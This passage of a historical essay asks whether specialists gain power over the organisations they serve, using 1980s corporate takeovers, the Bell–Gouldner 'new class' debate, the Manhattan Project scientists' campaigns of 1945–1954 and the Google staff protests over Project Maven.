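In 1931 Means thought it practically impossible for an outsider to buy a majority of General Motors, because it would take too much money. Size gave companies much less protection in the 1980s. Investors had begun to buy large amounts of high-risk "junk" bonds, so a bidder could borrow most of the price against the target's own assets and future earnings. Federal officials had become more relaxed about mergers, and the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that obstructed takeovers. Pension and investment funds owned more of the shares than before, and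 few of the people running them felt any loyalty to management when a bidder offered a good price.

Gerald Davis, Kristina Diekmann and Catherine Tinsley found in *The Decline and Fall of the Conglomerate Firm in the 1980s* (1994) that about 28% of the 500 largest American manufacturers received a takeover bid between 1980 and 1990. Mark Mitchell and Harold Mulherin (1996), using a broader sample of large companies and a wider definition of a bid, found that nearly half received one during the decade. Many of these bids were friendly, so neither figure measures how often owners forced managers out. But managers who kept their jobs still saw takeovers at other firms, and many companies sold divisions or took on debt to deter bidders.

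Owners' impatience was only one cause of the takeovers. In *The Impact of Industry Shocks on Takeover and Restructuring Activity*, Mitchell and Mulherin showed that bids clustered in industries that had recently gone through deregulation, a change in oil prices or new foreign competition. Some of those companies would have had to shrink whoever owned them, and takeovers largely determined who made the cuts and how soon.

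Galbraith's technostructure gave little protection against takeovers because bidders seldom needed to question its technical decisions. A bidder could buy a company with six unrelated businesses, sell five of them to firms already in those industries, and leave the engineers in each to carry on under a new owner. Layoffs after hostile takeovers fell disproportionately on senior white-collar employees, but the savings covered only a modest part of the premium that bidders paid.

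### What executives kept

Companies also changed how they paid their chief executives. In 1990 the economists Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by only $3.25 for every $1,000 that shareholders gained or lost. A chief executive paid this way had little reason to close a failing division he enjoyed running. Boards began to grant far more shares and options. Bengt Holmström and Steven Kaplan's *Corporate Governance and Merger Activity in the United States* (2001) reports that these rose from under a fifth of chief executives' pay in 1980 to almost half in 1994. Executives could now get rich by making the same changes to their companies that a takeover bidder would have made.

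Managers had more power of their own than the economics blog Digitopoly (2017) allowed when it judged, fifty years after Galbraith's book appeared, that the book's worries about corporate power had been largely wrong. They fought hostile takeovers in the 1980s with considerable success. Many companies adopted the "poison pill", which lets every shareholder except a hostile bidder buy new shares at a discount, so that the bidder's stake shrinks. State legislatures passed new laws against takeovers, often at the request of local companies. Hostile bids became much rarer in the 1990s.

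Even share-based pay can be interpreted in two ways. Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued in *Pay without Performance* (2004) that chief executives had enough influence over their boards to help set their own pay, and that many of their options paid out when the whole market rose, regardless of how the company had done. In 1988 the chief executive of RJR Nabisco, a tobacco and food company, tried to buy the firm with borrowed money. His group's final offer was nominally slightly higher than the investment firm KKR's, but the board judged the two roughly equal and chose KKR's, which was worth about $25 billion. KKR then replaced him, and he left with more than $50 million.

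The case that the specialists kept their power is weaker. Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon and Andrea Patacconi, in *The Decline of Science in Corporate R&D* (2018), found that scientists at large American companies published less and less between 1980 and 2006, and that investors came to value corporate research less. The change may owe more to foreign competition and narrower product lines than to shareholder pressure. Either way, the technostructure seems to have been unable to protect the work that many of its members cared about most.

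Galbraith's own rule was that power should go to whoever is hardest to replace. He was probably right that nobody could cheaply rebuild a large company's organisation, but a bidder who bought the shares got the organisation too and only had to replace a few people at the top. Until the 1980s, replacing them was expensive because a challenger had to win over or buy out thousands of shareholders. Owners regained control once they could replace managers cheaply. Shares with extra votes for founders would have prevented this, as they can at founder-controlled AI companies today, but few large American companies had them at the time. The specialists could also have made replacing managers expensive by leaving with them, but most seem to have stayed.

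## Bell and Gouldner: the forecast of a ruling class of the educated

Galbraith's technostructure consisted of specialists inside large companies. Governments, hospitals, universities and newspapers had also come to depend on educated people, and in the 1970s several sociologists asked more broadly whether educated people would end up running society. The best-known answers were Daniel Bell's *The Coming of Post-Industrial Society* (1973) and Alvin Gouldner's *The Future of Intellectuals and the Rise of the New Class* (1979). Critics often treated both men as predicting a "new class" whose claim to power rests on education and expertise rather than on property, though that description fits Gouldner much better than Bell.

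### Bell: experts advise, politicians decide

Bell, a Harvard sociologist, expected a new kind of society to emerge over the next thirty to fifty years. Most people would provide services instead of making goods, professional and technical workers would become the leading occupational group, and theoretical knowledge would become the central resource. He wrote in *Welcome to the post-industrial society* (1976) that innovation increasingly came from codified theory "rather than from 'random' inventions". Nineteenth-century inventors had improved steelmaking and built telephones without knowing much science, but a chemist who wants to make a new plastic has to understand its molecules first.

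He also expected mathematical models and simulations to replace much of the intuitive judgement used in running complex organisations. The 1999 edition, excerpted in New Learning Online's *Daniel Bell on the Post-Industrial Society*, adds a "knowledge theory of value", in which knowledge replaces labour as the main source of economic value.

Bell didn't think scientists would rule. He treated the economy (including occupations), politics and culture as separate realms, and he held that a change in the first doesn't determine what happens in the other two, a point that the Los Angeles Times' *Why Daniel Bell Keeps Getting It Right* highlights. An engineer can estimate a dam's cost and power output, but engineering doesn't settle a dispute over whose valley to flood, because the people involved want different things. A contributor to Partisan Review (1969) had similarly argued that a technocratic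 elite would struggle to find purely technical criteria for political decisions.

Bell also doubted that educated people would act together. He divided them into scientists, people who apply science, administrators, and people in the arts and religion. He thought their political interests would depend more on where they worked than on which group they belonged to. A physicist at a weapons laboratory and a physicist at a university have the same training but lobby for different budgets.

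The historian Christopher Lasch, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, suspected that Bell found rule by men of knowledge attractive and had to talk himself out of it. Bell protested in a letter to the magazine that he had spent an entire chapter denying that technocrats could hold power.

Bell was partly to blame for the confusion. In *The Politics of the Future*, the sociologist Lewis Coser (1974) found one passage where Bell treats corporate power as predominant and another where technical skill is the base of power and scientists become prominent. Bell wrote elsewhere that control lay "not in a successor-occupational class but in the political order", and that it was an open question who would manage that order. Coser complained that Bell knew what the politics of the future would be about but had no idea who would be in charge.

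Coser also questioned whether being indispensable gives anyone power. If it did, he wrote, sanitation workers and babysitters would be a formidable political force. In his view, a group gains power over society only if its members consciously want to act together for aims beyond their own occupation.

Sanitation workers are a better example than Coser perhaps realised. Those in New York went on strike for nine days in February 1968, and rubbish piled up in the streets. The strike gave them a great deal of bargaining power, which they used to win a pay rise, and nobody thought they were trying to govern the city.

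### Gouldner: a class that owns knowledge

Gouldner did expect educated people to eventually become a ruling class. According to *The future of the intellectuals* (McGowan, 2016), Marx saw two classes under capitalism, owners and workers, and Gouldner added a third. This class consisted of the technical intelligentsia, such as engineers and scientists, and humanistic intellectuals, such as writers and critics.

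Both parts own what Gouldner called cultural capital. Partisan Review (1980) quotes his definition, which covers knowledge that people have produced through work and culture and that carries "socially enforceable and culturally recognized" claims to income. For example, the law stops people without a medical licence from practising, so a doctor can earn an income from her training much as a landlord earns one from a building.

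The two parts also share a way of arguing, the "culture of critical discourse". It requires speakers to justify their claims with reasons that anyone may examine, rather than appeal to rank or tradition. Gouldner thought this habit made educated people troublesome subordinates, because they would expect a manager or minister to give reasons too. In a passage that *University and Class Warfare* quotes, he wrote that this culture "subverts all establishments, social limits, and privileges, including its own".

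Marx believed that the working class would free everybody by freeing itself, and he therefore considered it a "universal" class. Gouldner thought the educated might now come closest to that role, since everyone benefits from free inquiry and better technology. He called them a flawed universal class because they also wanted power for themselves and gained from keeping their skills scarce. An unsympathetic article in Quadrant (1983) quotes his remark that the new class wants government by those with "superior competence, wisdom, and science", that is, by its own members.

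Gouldner thought Galbraith had exaggerated how much power specialists already had, but he believed it was growing. He expected blocked careers to push them into conflict with the owners. There would be more graduates than good jobs, and those who found jobs would resent taking orders from people who knew less than they did.

The weak step in the forecast is the one from owning knowledge to holding power. Partisan Review naturally inferred that if expertise is the most important form of capital, everyone who has it must ultimately share power. That doesn't follow if experts compete with one another for the same jobs.

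### Planners in the East, professionals in the West

György Konrád, a novelist, and Iván Szelényi, a sociologist, made a related forecast in *The Intellectuals on the Road to Class Power*, which they wrote in Hungary in the early 1970s. The police arrested both of them in 1974, and the book came out in English in 1979. Szelényi later discussed Gouldner's version of the forecast in *Gouldner's theory of intellectuals as a flawed universal class* (1982).

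Their argument starts with how an economy divides up what it produces. Under capitalism, owners decide how to use profits because the profits are theirs. Under state socialism, planners collected the surplus and decided whether to spend it on steelworks or flats, and they justified this by claiming to know what society needed. Konrád and Szelényi thought that because this power was justified by knowledge rather than property, intellectuals had a chance they had nowhere else to become a ruling class. Party officials still had the final say, but the two men expected them to share it with the educated as the economy grew harder to run.

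Barbara and John Ehrenreich published *The Professional-Managerial Class* in the American magazine *Radical America* in 1977. The title refers to salaried people who work with their minds, own no significant productive property, and keep capitalist society running by managing, teaching or advising others. The Ehrenreichs estimated that this class made up 20 to 25% of the US population. Its members clashed with owners, who limited their independence, and with workers, whom they supervised and instructed. The Ehrenreichs wrote mainly to explain why the American left drew so many members from this class and so few from the working class, and they didn't forecast that the professional-managerial class would rule.

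### Numbers and pay

Bell's forecast of growth in professional and technical work was the easiest to check, and it held up well. He reported that the United States had 3.9 million such workers in 1940 and 8.6 million in 1964. By the early 2020s, professional occupations employed nearly 40 million people, about a quarter of all American workers, though the official categories have changed since Bell wrote.

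Graduates' pay advantage was less steady. In *The Overeducated American* (1976), the economist Richard Freeman showed that it had shrunk as the large post-war generation left university, which fits Gouldner's picture of frustrated graduates. But the advantage then recovered. In *Skills, Education, and the Rise of Earnings Inequality Among the "Other 99 Percent"* (2014), David Autor found that among American men working full time, the gap in median earnings between college and high-school graduates roughly doubled after inflation, from about $17,000 in 1979 to $35,000 in 2012.

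Professionals' growing numbers and comfortable salaries are not good evidence of power, since growing numbers also make each professional easier to replace, and a comfortable salary gives them less reason to challenge whoever pays it.

### Did educated people want the same things?

Steven Brint, an American sociologist, tested the idea of a dissenting new class in *"New-Class" and Cumulative Trend Explanations of the Liberal Political Attitudes of Professionals* (1984). He used the General Social Survey, a recurring national survey of Americans' opinions. Because theorists disagreed about who belonged to the class, he tried several definitions. Professionals were more liberal than business owners and executives, but they showed little general hostility to business. The most liberal were younger people and those in social and cultural occupations. Gouldner had expected a common way of arguing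 to unite engineers with humanists, but there was little evidence of this in the survey.

Professionals moved left over the following decades. Brint, Michaela Curran and Matthew Mahutga used the same survey to track opinion on 15 topics from 1974 to 2018, and found a leftward trend on ten. On redistribution, poverty, policing and the influence of corporations, professionals and managers became more liberal while blue-collar workers became more conservative, according to UC Riverside (2022), where Brint and Mahutga work. These results are closer to Gouldner's prediction than anything Brint found in 1984. But they are averages, and two groups can both move left without agreeing on much.

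Putting professionals and managers in a single class, as the Ehrenreichs do, also hides a difference in how they vote, if Gallup's findings from the spring of 2012 are typical. Professionals leaned towards Barack Obama, while business owners, managers and executives favoured Mitt Romney.

The best evidence on voting comes from Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty (2021), who combined surveys from more than 300 elections in 21 Western democracies between 1948 and 2020 in *Brahmin Left Versus Merchant Right*. For each election, they compared support for left-wing parties among the most educated tenth of voters with support among everyone else, then did the same for the tenth with the highest incomes. Their long-run averages cover the twelve countries with data since the 1960s and adjust for age, sex, religion and other characteristics.

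In the 1960s the most educated voters were 15 percentage points less likely than others to vote for the left. That gap closed by about five points a decade and disappeared in the 1990s, and by 2016–2020 the most educated were 10 points more likely to vote for the left. The richest tenth of voters were also 15 points less likely to vote for the left in the 1960s, but that gap has narrowed only to about 10 points. Portugal and Ireland were the only countries where the education gap had not reversed.

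Education did become a political dividing line, long before most commentators noticed. Gethin and colleagues link the change to parties' growing emphasis on social and cultural questions, such as immigration and the environment, though they warn that party manifestos can't establish the cause. They call the result a "multi-elite" system, in which one coalition tends to attract educated voters, the other tends to attract rich voters, and the two alternate in government.

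That falls short of a ruling class of the educated. With a 10-point gap, if 48% of other voters choose the left, 58% of the most educated do, and about four in ten of the most educated still vote for someone else. Many people, such as surgeons and senior engineers, are both highly educated and rich, and the averages are little help in predicting how any one of them will vote.

### Less freedom at work

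Many professionals lost control over their own work, though a rising class would be expected to gain it. Dissent's *Is There a “New Working Class”?* had already argued that mass university education was turning old-style professionals into paid employees of institutions. In American medicine, for example, about three-quarters of doctors owned all or part of their practice in the early 1980s, but fewer than half did by 2018, according to the American Medical Association's surveys.

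An employee may still have plenty of freedom, so ownership alone doesn't determine who has influence. In *Changing Patterns of Task Discretion in Britain* (2004), Duncan Gallie, Alan Felstead and Francis Green found that the influence workers reported having over their own tasks fell between 1992 and 2001, even though jobs were demanding more skill. Bell and Gouldner would both have expected skill and discretion to rise together.

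In *Professionals as Workers* (1982), the sociologist Charles Derber distinguished between losing control over how to do the work and losing control over what the work is for. He thought professionals had largely lost the second kind of control but kept much of the first. An engineer, for example, may choose how to test a missile's guidance system but have no say in whether the company builds missiles. Engineers had been in this position since Veblen's time, and doctors and lawyers were now joining them.

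The Ehrenreichs eventually concluded, in *Death of a Yuppie Dream* (2013), that their class had split into a prosperous upper part that had moved closer to the owners and a lower part, including many journalists and university teachers, that had lost secure jobs.

### Who was in charge?

Educated people do fill most high offices. Nearly every member of the US Congress has a degree, and so do most chief executives of large companies. But so do most of their opponents, their advisers and the people they dismiss. A degree therefore helps explain who takes part in decisions, but explains very little about whose view prevails.

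Brint's *In an Age of Experts* (1994) examines what professionals could get governments to do. They had most influence when a question was technical and no powerful group cared much about the answer. When voters or large companies did care, politicians and organised interests took over. Brint also thought that the professions, which had once justified themselves by their service to the public, now did so by the skill they sold. That gave them less reason to claim a say in how the buyer used it.

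The theory was most likely to hold in countries where planners controlled the economy. In 2002, all nine members of China's top leadership body, the Politburo Standing Committee, had trained as engineers. They had also spent decades rising through the Communist Party, which chose them. Only two of the seven members who took office in 2012 had engineering degrees, and the party's control was as firm as before. Engineering had been a good route to power in China, but the engineers held that power through their positions in the party.

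In Hungary, party officials kept the final say until 1989. Intellectuals then reached office, and the first prime minister after free elections, József Antall, was a historian. But the planned economy, through which Konrád and Szelényi had expected intellectuals to gain power, was collapsing. Szelényi, Gil Eyal and Eleanor Townsley found in *Making Capitalism without Capitalists* (1998) that managers and technical experts had done unusually well in the early 1990s in central Europe, where hardly anyone was yet rich enough to own large firms. Foreign companies soon bought many of those firms.

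In *Theories of the New Class* (2004), Szelényi and Lawrence King reviewed the tradition and concluded that educated groups had made several attempts at class power, none of which lasted. First Things' *The New Class Reconsidered* suggests that one reason the later attempts failed is that the new class depended on the state, and from the 1970s markets took over part of the state's role. Companies still needed experts and often paid them more than governments had, but the companies' owners again made the major decisions.

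Bell was therefore right that the professions would grow without taking command. Gouldner was right that education would gain political and cultural weight of its own, but he has so far been wrong about where that would lead. His forecast required educated people to form one group with one aim, and they divided by occupation, income, employer and party. A few hundred specialists with the same training and employer could meet that condition much more easily than 40 million professionals, provided they also agree on what they want.

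## The nuclear scientists, 1945–1954

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had much more in common with one another than members of the educated class that Gouldner described. Most of them worked for one employer, the US Army's Manhattan Project, in a handful of secret laboratories, and few people elsewhere could have done the work. Between 1945 and 1954, many of them opposed the government's nuclear plans three times, then tried to help their best-known colleague, J. Robert Oppenheimer, keep his security clearance. They got much of what they wanted in only one of these four efforts.

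President Dwight Eisenhower nevertheless came to think that such people might become too powerful. In his farewell address, he warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite" (Eisenhower 1961). Just before that, he had warned of the opposite danger, that federal jobs and money could come to dominate scholars, but people quote that warning much less often. He later told an adviser that he had been thinking of the physicist Edward Teller and the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun. Both had pressed for more weapons, so his warning was hardly aimed at scientists who wanted fewer.

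The political scientist Don K. Price gave a more measured account in *The Scientific Estate* (1965). He placed scientists, professionals, administrators and politicians on a spectrum from truth to power. He argued that society lets scientists govern themselves because they claim only to find out what is true, and that people have to answer more to the public the closer they come to using power. If Price was right, the nuclear scientists should have had more success asking for freedom to do research than asking for a say over weapons.

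### The bomb and Japan, 1945

The decision to use the bomb belonged to President Harry Truman. His Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, took advice from the Interim Committee, which had a panel of four scientists. General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project and controlled which papers left it.

The main objections came from the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, which had produced the first chain reaction and worked out how to make plutonium. By 1945 the urgent work had moved elsewhere, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that this gave the Chicago scientists time for second thoughts. The move also left them with little leverage, because a strike in Chicago that summer would hardly have delayed the bomb.

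In June, a month after Germany surrendered, seven of them wrote a secret report under the physicist James Franck. *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that America could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years, because foreign scientists already knew the basic physics. The seven thought a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control, so it would be better to show the weapon to other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They argued that if international control was hopeless, America should hide the bomb as long as it could, so that its rivals started the arms race late. They admitted that this might fail if the public wouldn't keep paying for a weapon it had never seen.

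Franck's group expected other countries to overcome America's head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years later, with some help from spies.

Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Stimson. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory and sat on the scientific panel, left it at Stimson's office with a note complaining that it left out the lives the bomb might save. The Interim Committee had already recommended using the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by homes. Ptak (2008) reproduces the wording of that recommendation.

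Compton's panel gave its own advice on 16 June. The other members were Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. The Science Panel (1945) recommended that America tell Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it, but could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. It added that its members had "no claim to special competence" in political or military problems. Stimson could ignore Franck's proposal without defying scientific advice, because four more senior scientists saw no alternative to military use.

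Leo Szilard, who had first conceived of the nuclear chain reaction and belonged to Franck's committee, tried to reach Truman directly. Others had found direct appeals to leaders risky. When the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union about the bomb, Churchill suggested locking Bohr up, according to Mian, Prager and von Hippel (2021).

The first version of Szilard's petition asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures, according to a note in *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, and Szilard rewrote it to attract more. The weaker second version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked only that America publish its surrender terms in detail and give Japan a chance to accept them before using the bombs. It was dated 17 July and had 70 signatures, including Szilard's.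 The only other member of Franck's committee who signed it was the doctor J. J. Nickson.

Oppenheimer stopped Szilard's petition from circulating at Los Alamos. Teller, who worked there, told Szilard that scientists were not entitled to a say in the bomb's use just because they had happened to build it. In Chicago, Szilard gave the petition to Compton, who passed it to Groves's deputy, who passed it to Groves. According to the Nuclear Museum, Groves held it until August, and one of Stimson's assistants then filed it as secret. Neither Stimson nor Truman saw it.

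The Allies published surrender terms on 26 July, and Japan rebuffed them before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August. That roughly met the petition's main condition, although the terms left the emperor's future open and didn't mention the atomic bomb. Truman hadn't read the petition, so it can't have influenced these events.

Compton also had Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, poll the Chicago scientists in mid-July. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (Daniels, 1945) records 150 votes, from about two-thirds of those eligible.

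| Preferred course | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would best bring a quick surrender at least cost in American lives | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then another chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give an experimental demonstration in America with Japanese observers, then another chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
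| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

*Unexpected Opposition*, an account of the episode, claims that someone manipulated these figures to suggest that 87% favoured military use. The first three rows do add up to 87%, but the third describes something close to Franck's proposal. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan", is also ambiguous because it could mean bombing an isolated naval base or a city. Compton told Groves's deputy that he too preferred a military demonstration. The poll shows that most of the laboratory wanted Japan to get another chance to surrender, but disagreed about what should happen first.

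Szilard did not expect his petition to achieve much, but he wanted scientists to put their objection on record, much as AI staff do when they sign open letters, though secrecy rules kept the public from reading his. In *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, Szilard (1945) told colleagues that they would have less excuse for silence than Germans who had failed to protest against the Nazis. Officials later drew up lists that sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many had left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that the army used these lists to punish the signers. That is plausible, but the lists alone don't prove it.

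### Joseph Rotblat and those who stayed

None of the petition's organisers called for a walkout. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had come to Los Alamos with the British team, is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. He had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he left in December 1944, once it was clear that Germany wouldn't have one. IEER's *Always the Target* recounts that the security authorities forbade him to discuss his decision with colleagues. He let his colleagues think he was going home to look for his wife, who had been trapped in Poland.

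In Hirschman's terms, Rotblat's departure was exit without voice. It couldn't start an argument at Los Alamos because hardly anyone there knew why he left, and it caused no noticeable delay because other physicists could do his work. He later helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

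In a 1985 memoir, Rotblat recalled why others stayed. Many were curious whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, said that in the rush to finish he had forgotten to think about why he had joined.

### Civilian control, 1945–1946

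Hiroshima made the bomb public, and lawmakers then had to decide who would control atomic energy. On 3 October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May–Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission that could include military officers. Anyone who broke the bill's secrecy rules could have gone to prison for ten years.

Many of the scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, a project site in Tennessee, thought the bill would keep physics under the army in peacetime. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found the bill acceptable, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The opponents were mostly less famous and less senior, but this time they won.

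*December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) describes how the scientists organised. Staff at different laboratories telegraphed and telephoned one another, and by the end of October the four main sites had agreed to send people to Washington to meet senators three times a week. They asked for civilian control, looser secrecy and international control of atomic weapons. Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, introduced another, which originally gave the scientists most of what they wanted in domestic policy.

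The standard history of this campaign is Alice Kimball Smith's *A Peril and a Hope* (1965). Smith had lived at Los Alamos, where her husband was a metallurgist and Oppenheimer a friend, and she later helped edit the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as the Nuclear Museum notes. These ties gave her excellent access and some reason to be sympathetic to the movement.

Others besides the scientists opposed the bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg held it up with a procedural manoeuvre, and Truman's own budget officials disliked it because its part-time commissioners would have been largely beyond the President's control. Truman might have dropped it for that reason alone. But the House committee had planned to finish its hearings in a single day, and according to a contemporary report in TIME's *The Atomic Age*, it began revising the bill under a flood of protests from scientists. The scientists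 probably caused the delay that gave other objections time to build.

The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946, created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) with five full-time members. The House had wanted a military representative on the commission, but TIME reported that it gave way to the Senate, and the armed forces got a liaison committee instead. The scientists did badly on secrecy. News of a Soviet spy ring had broken in February, and the final Act allowed the death penalty for passing on atomic secrets with intent to harm the United States. In The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*, Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist who had lobbied in Washington, called the legislation "terrible but not as bad as it might have been".

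International control, which many of the scientists cared about most, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on terms. The civilian control they had won at home was also partly lost. The AEC kept custody of almost all the finished bombs under Truman, but the military took custody of nearly all of them from Eisenhower's presidency onwards, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The number of weapons also grew under civilian control, from about ten bombs held by the AEC in 1946 to more than a thousand by 1953.

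### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1950

The 1946 Act gave scientists an official channel, the AEC's General Advisory Committee, and Oppenheimer became its chairman. The committee faced its hardest question after the Soviet test of August 1949, when it had to advise on whether to build a hydrogen bomb. Physicists had discussed this bomb, or "Super", since the war. It would fuse light atoms instead of splitting heavy ones and could devastate 100 square miles or more. Lewis Strauss, a former banker who sat on the AEC, wrote a memorandum proposing an all-out effort to build it. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) said he believed his memorandum had set off the debate.

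Oppenheimer's committee met at the end of October 1949, and all eight members present advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of them thought America should never build it. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to ask other countries to renounce it first. The committee gave this advice even though it thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. It didn't oppose nuclear weapons in general, and in the same report it complained that the country might not be producing enough material for atomic bombs (General Advisory Committee, 1949).

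The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) usually decided whether to develop a weapon itself, after consulting the Defense Department. In a paper printed in the U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, it said the hydrogen bomb's implications were too far-reaching for that and referred the decision to Truman. Three of the five commissioners opposed the programme, so the scientists who opposed it might have won if the AEC had kept the decision.

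At the White House they had much stronger opponents. Teller and Lawrence had been lobbying for the hydrogen bomb, the military chiefs wanted it, and so did McMahon, who now chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy. In a seven-minute meeting on 31 January 1950, Truman asked three advisers whether the Russians could build one. They said yes, and he concluded that he had no choice but to go ahead.

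The public couldn't read the committee's report until 1974. On 26 February 1950, almost four weeks after the decision, Szilard and the physicist Hans Bethe discussed the new weapon on national radio with two other scientists. *The Facts About the Hydrogen Bomb* (Bethe, Brown and colleagues, 1950) printed the discussion together with an attack on it by David Lilienthal, the AEC's former chairman, who had himself opposed the crash programme.

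Bethe at first refused to work on the hydrogen bomb but changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950. He later recalled thinking that if he didn't do the work, someone else would. In early 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a design that looked likely to work, and most of the remaining resistance among the advisers faded. In November 1952 Los Alamos tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. By then the government had opened a second weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, which Teller and Lawrence had demanded because they thought Los Alamos was too slow.

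### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

Oppenheimer stayed on as a consultant to the AEC and kept arguing over nuclear weapons policy. In a 1953 article, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Atomic Weapons and American Policy* reproduces, he wrote that America's twenty-thousandth bomb would not, in any deep strategic sense, offset the Soviet Union's two-thousandth. That November, a former aide to McMahon wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information. Strauss, whom Eisenhower had appointed AEC chairman, let Oppenheimer choose between resigning quietly and facing a hearing.

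Oppenheimer chose the hearing, which lasted from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The charges covered his prewar ties to communist friends and relatives, lies he had told security officers in 1943, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Fermi, Bethe, Rabi and other eminent scientists testified for him. Rabi pointed out that the AEC did not need a hearing, because it could simply stop consulting Oppenheimer. Teller testified that he would feel safer if public matters "would rest in other hands".

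The hearing board found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the AEC agreed by four votes to one. The dissenters, Ward Evans on the board and Henry Smyth on the AEC, were the only scientists on either body. The AEC said it based its decision on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his advice about the hydrogen bomb. But it had known about most of those associations when it cleared him in 1947, which makes it hard to believe that the advice played no part.

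Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest against the decision to revoke Oppenheimer's security clearance, and many physicists shunned Teller for years for testifying against him, but the weapons laboratories kept working. The US Secretary of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death.

### Why civilian control was easier to win

McMahon took part in both of the big post-war decisions, and the scientists won only the one in which he supported them. Their expertise seems not to have been enough without an ally who held formal power. The Soviet test helps explain why they had fewer allies in 1949. In 1945 a congressman could give physicists more freedom without feeling that he was helping an enemy who already had the bomb.

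Secrecy mattered nearly as much. A bill before Congress is a public document, so a junior chemist from Oak Ridge could read it and tell a senator or a newspaper what was wrong with it. The decisions of summer 1945 and autumn 1949 were made in secret, so the scientists could appeal only to officials, who could shelve or overrule the appeal without explaining themselves to anyone.

The government also needed many more willing scientists for peacetime nuclear research than for a hydrogen bomb. To keep the research going, it had to persuade large numbers of them to stay when universities were offering them jobs. During the Senate fight over Lilienthal's appointment in 1947, Karl Compton, Arthur's brother and the head of MIT, warned that many might leave if Lilienthal was rejected, according to TIME's *National Affairs*. The threat was believable, though it may not have decided the outcome, since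 Lilienthal was also popular with the press. In the case of the hydrogen bomb, Teller and Lawrence were eager to start, so Oppenheimer's committee could not stop the work by refusing to endorse it.

This history fits Price's account fairly well, since the scientists had the most success on the rules for their own research and the least on the use of weapons. But his line from truth to power doesn't explain why Teller prevailed over Oppenheimer on the hydrogen bomb, since their advice was equally political. Teller recommended what the military and Congress already wanted, so his success is also weak evidence that scientists had captured the government.

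Physicists had more success later. The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* credits them with an essential part in limiting nuclear testing and missile defence. In both cases they worked with governments that had their own reasons to want an agreement, including public alarm about radioactive fallout and the cost of missile defences.

Eisenhower's less famous worry, about federal money, describes the scientists' position better. By 1950 the Defense Department and the AEC supplied nearly all federal funding for physics at American universities. A physicist could refuse to design weapons and return to teaching, but his laboratory would probably still depend on the same two agencies. To criticise a weapons programme with full knowledge of the facts, he needed a clearance that one of them could revoke.

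## Staff protests against military work at Google, 2018–2026

Google employees who objected to military work in 2018 had two advantages over the Chicago physicists of 1945: they could go to the newspapers, and other companies were eager to hire them. That spring, about 4,000 of them asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to give up a Pentagon contract, and Google let it lapse. In April 2026, more than 600 employees asked him to refuse a much broader contract, which Google signed the same day.

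Staff had no formal control in either year. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, so they can choose the board that Pichai answers to.

### Project Maven, 2018

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software to pick out vehicles, people and other objects, and Google agreed to help build it. Google said the work was for non-offensive purposes, but many employees thought better analysis of drone video would help the military choose whom to kill.

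Roughly 4,000 people signed the petition against Maven, according to NeuronFeed. They asked Pichai to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never build warfare technology. Gizmodo reported in May 2018 that about a dozen employees had resigned. On 1 June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired the following year.

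A week later Pichai published AI principles. They ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and surveillance that breaks internationally accepted norms, according to FayerWayer's *¿Están usando IA para la guerra?* (2024). This was less than the petition had asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

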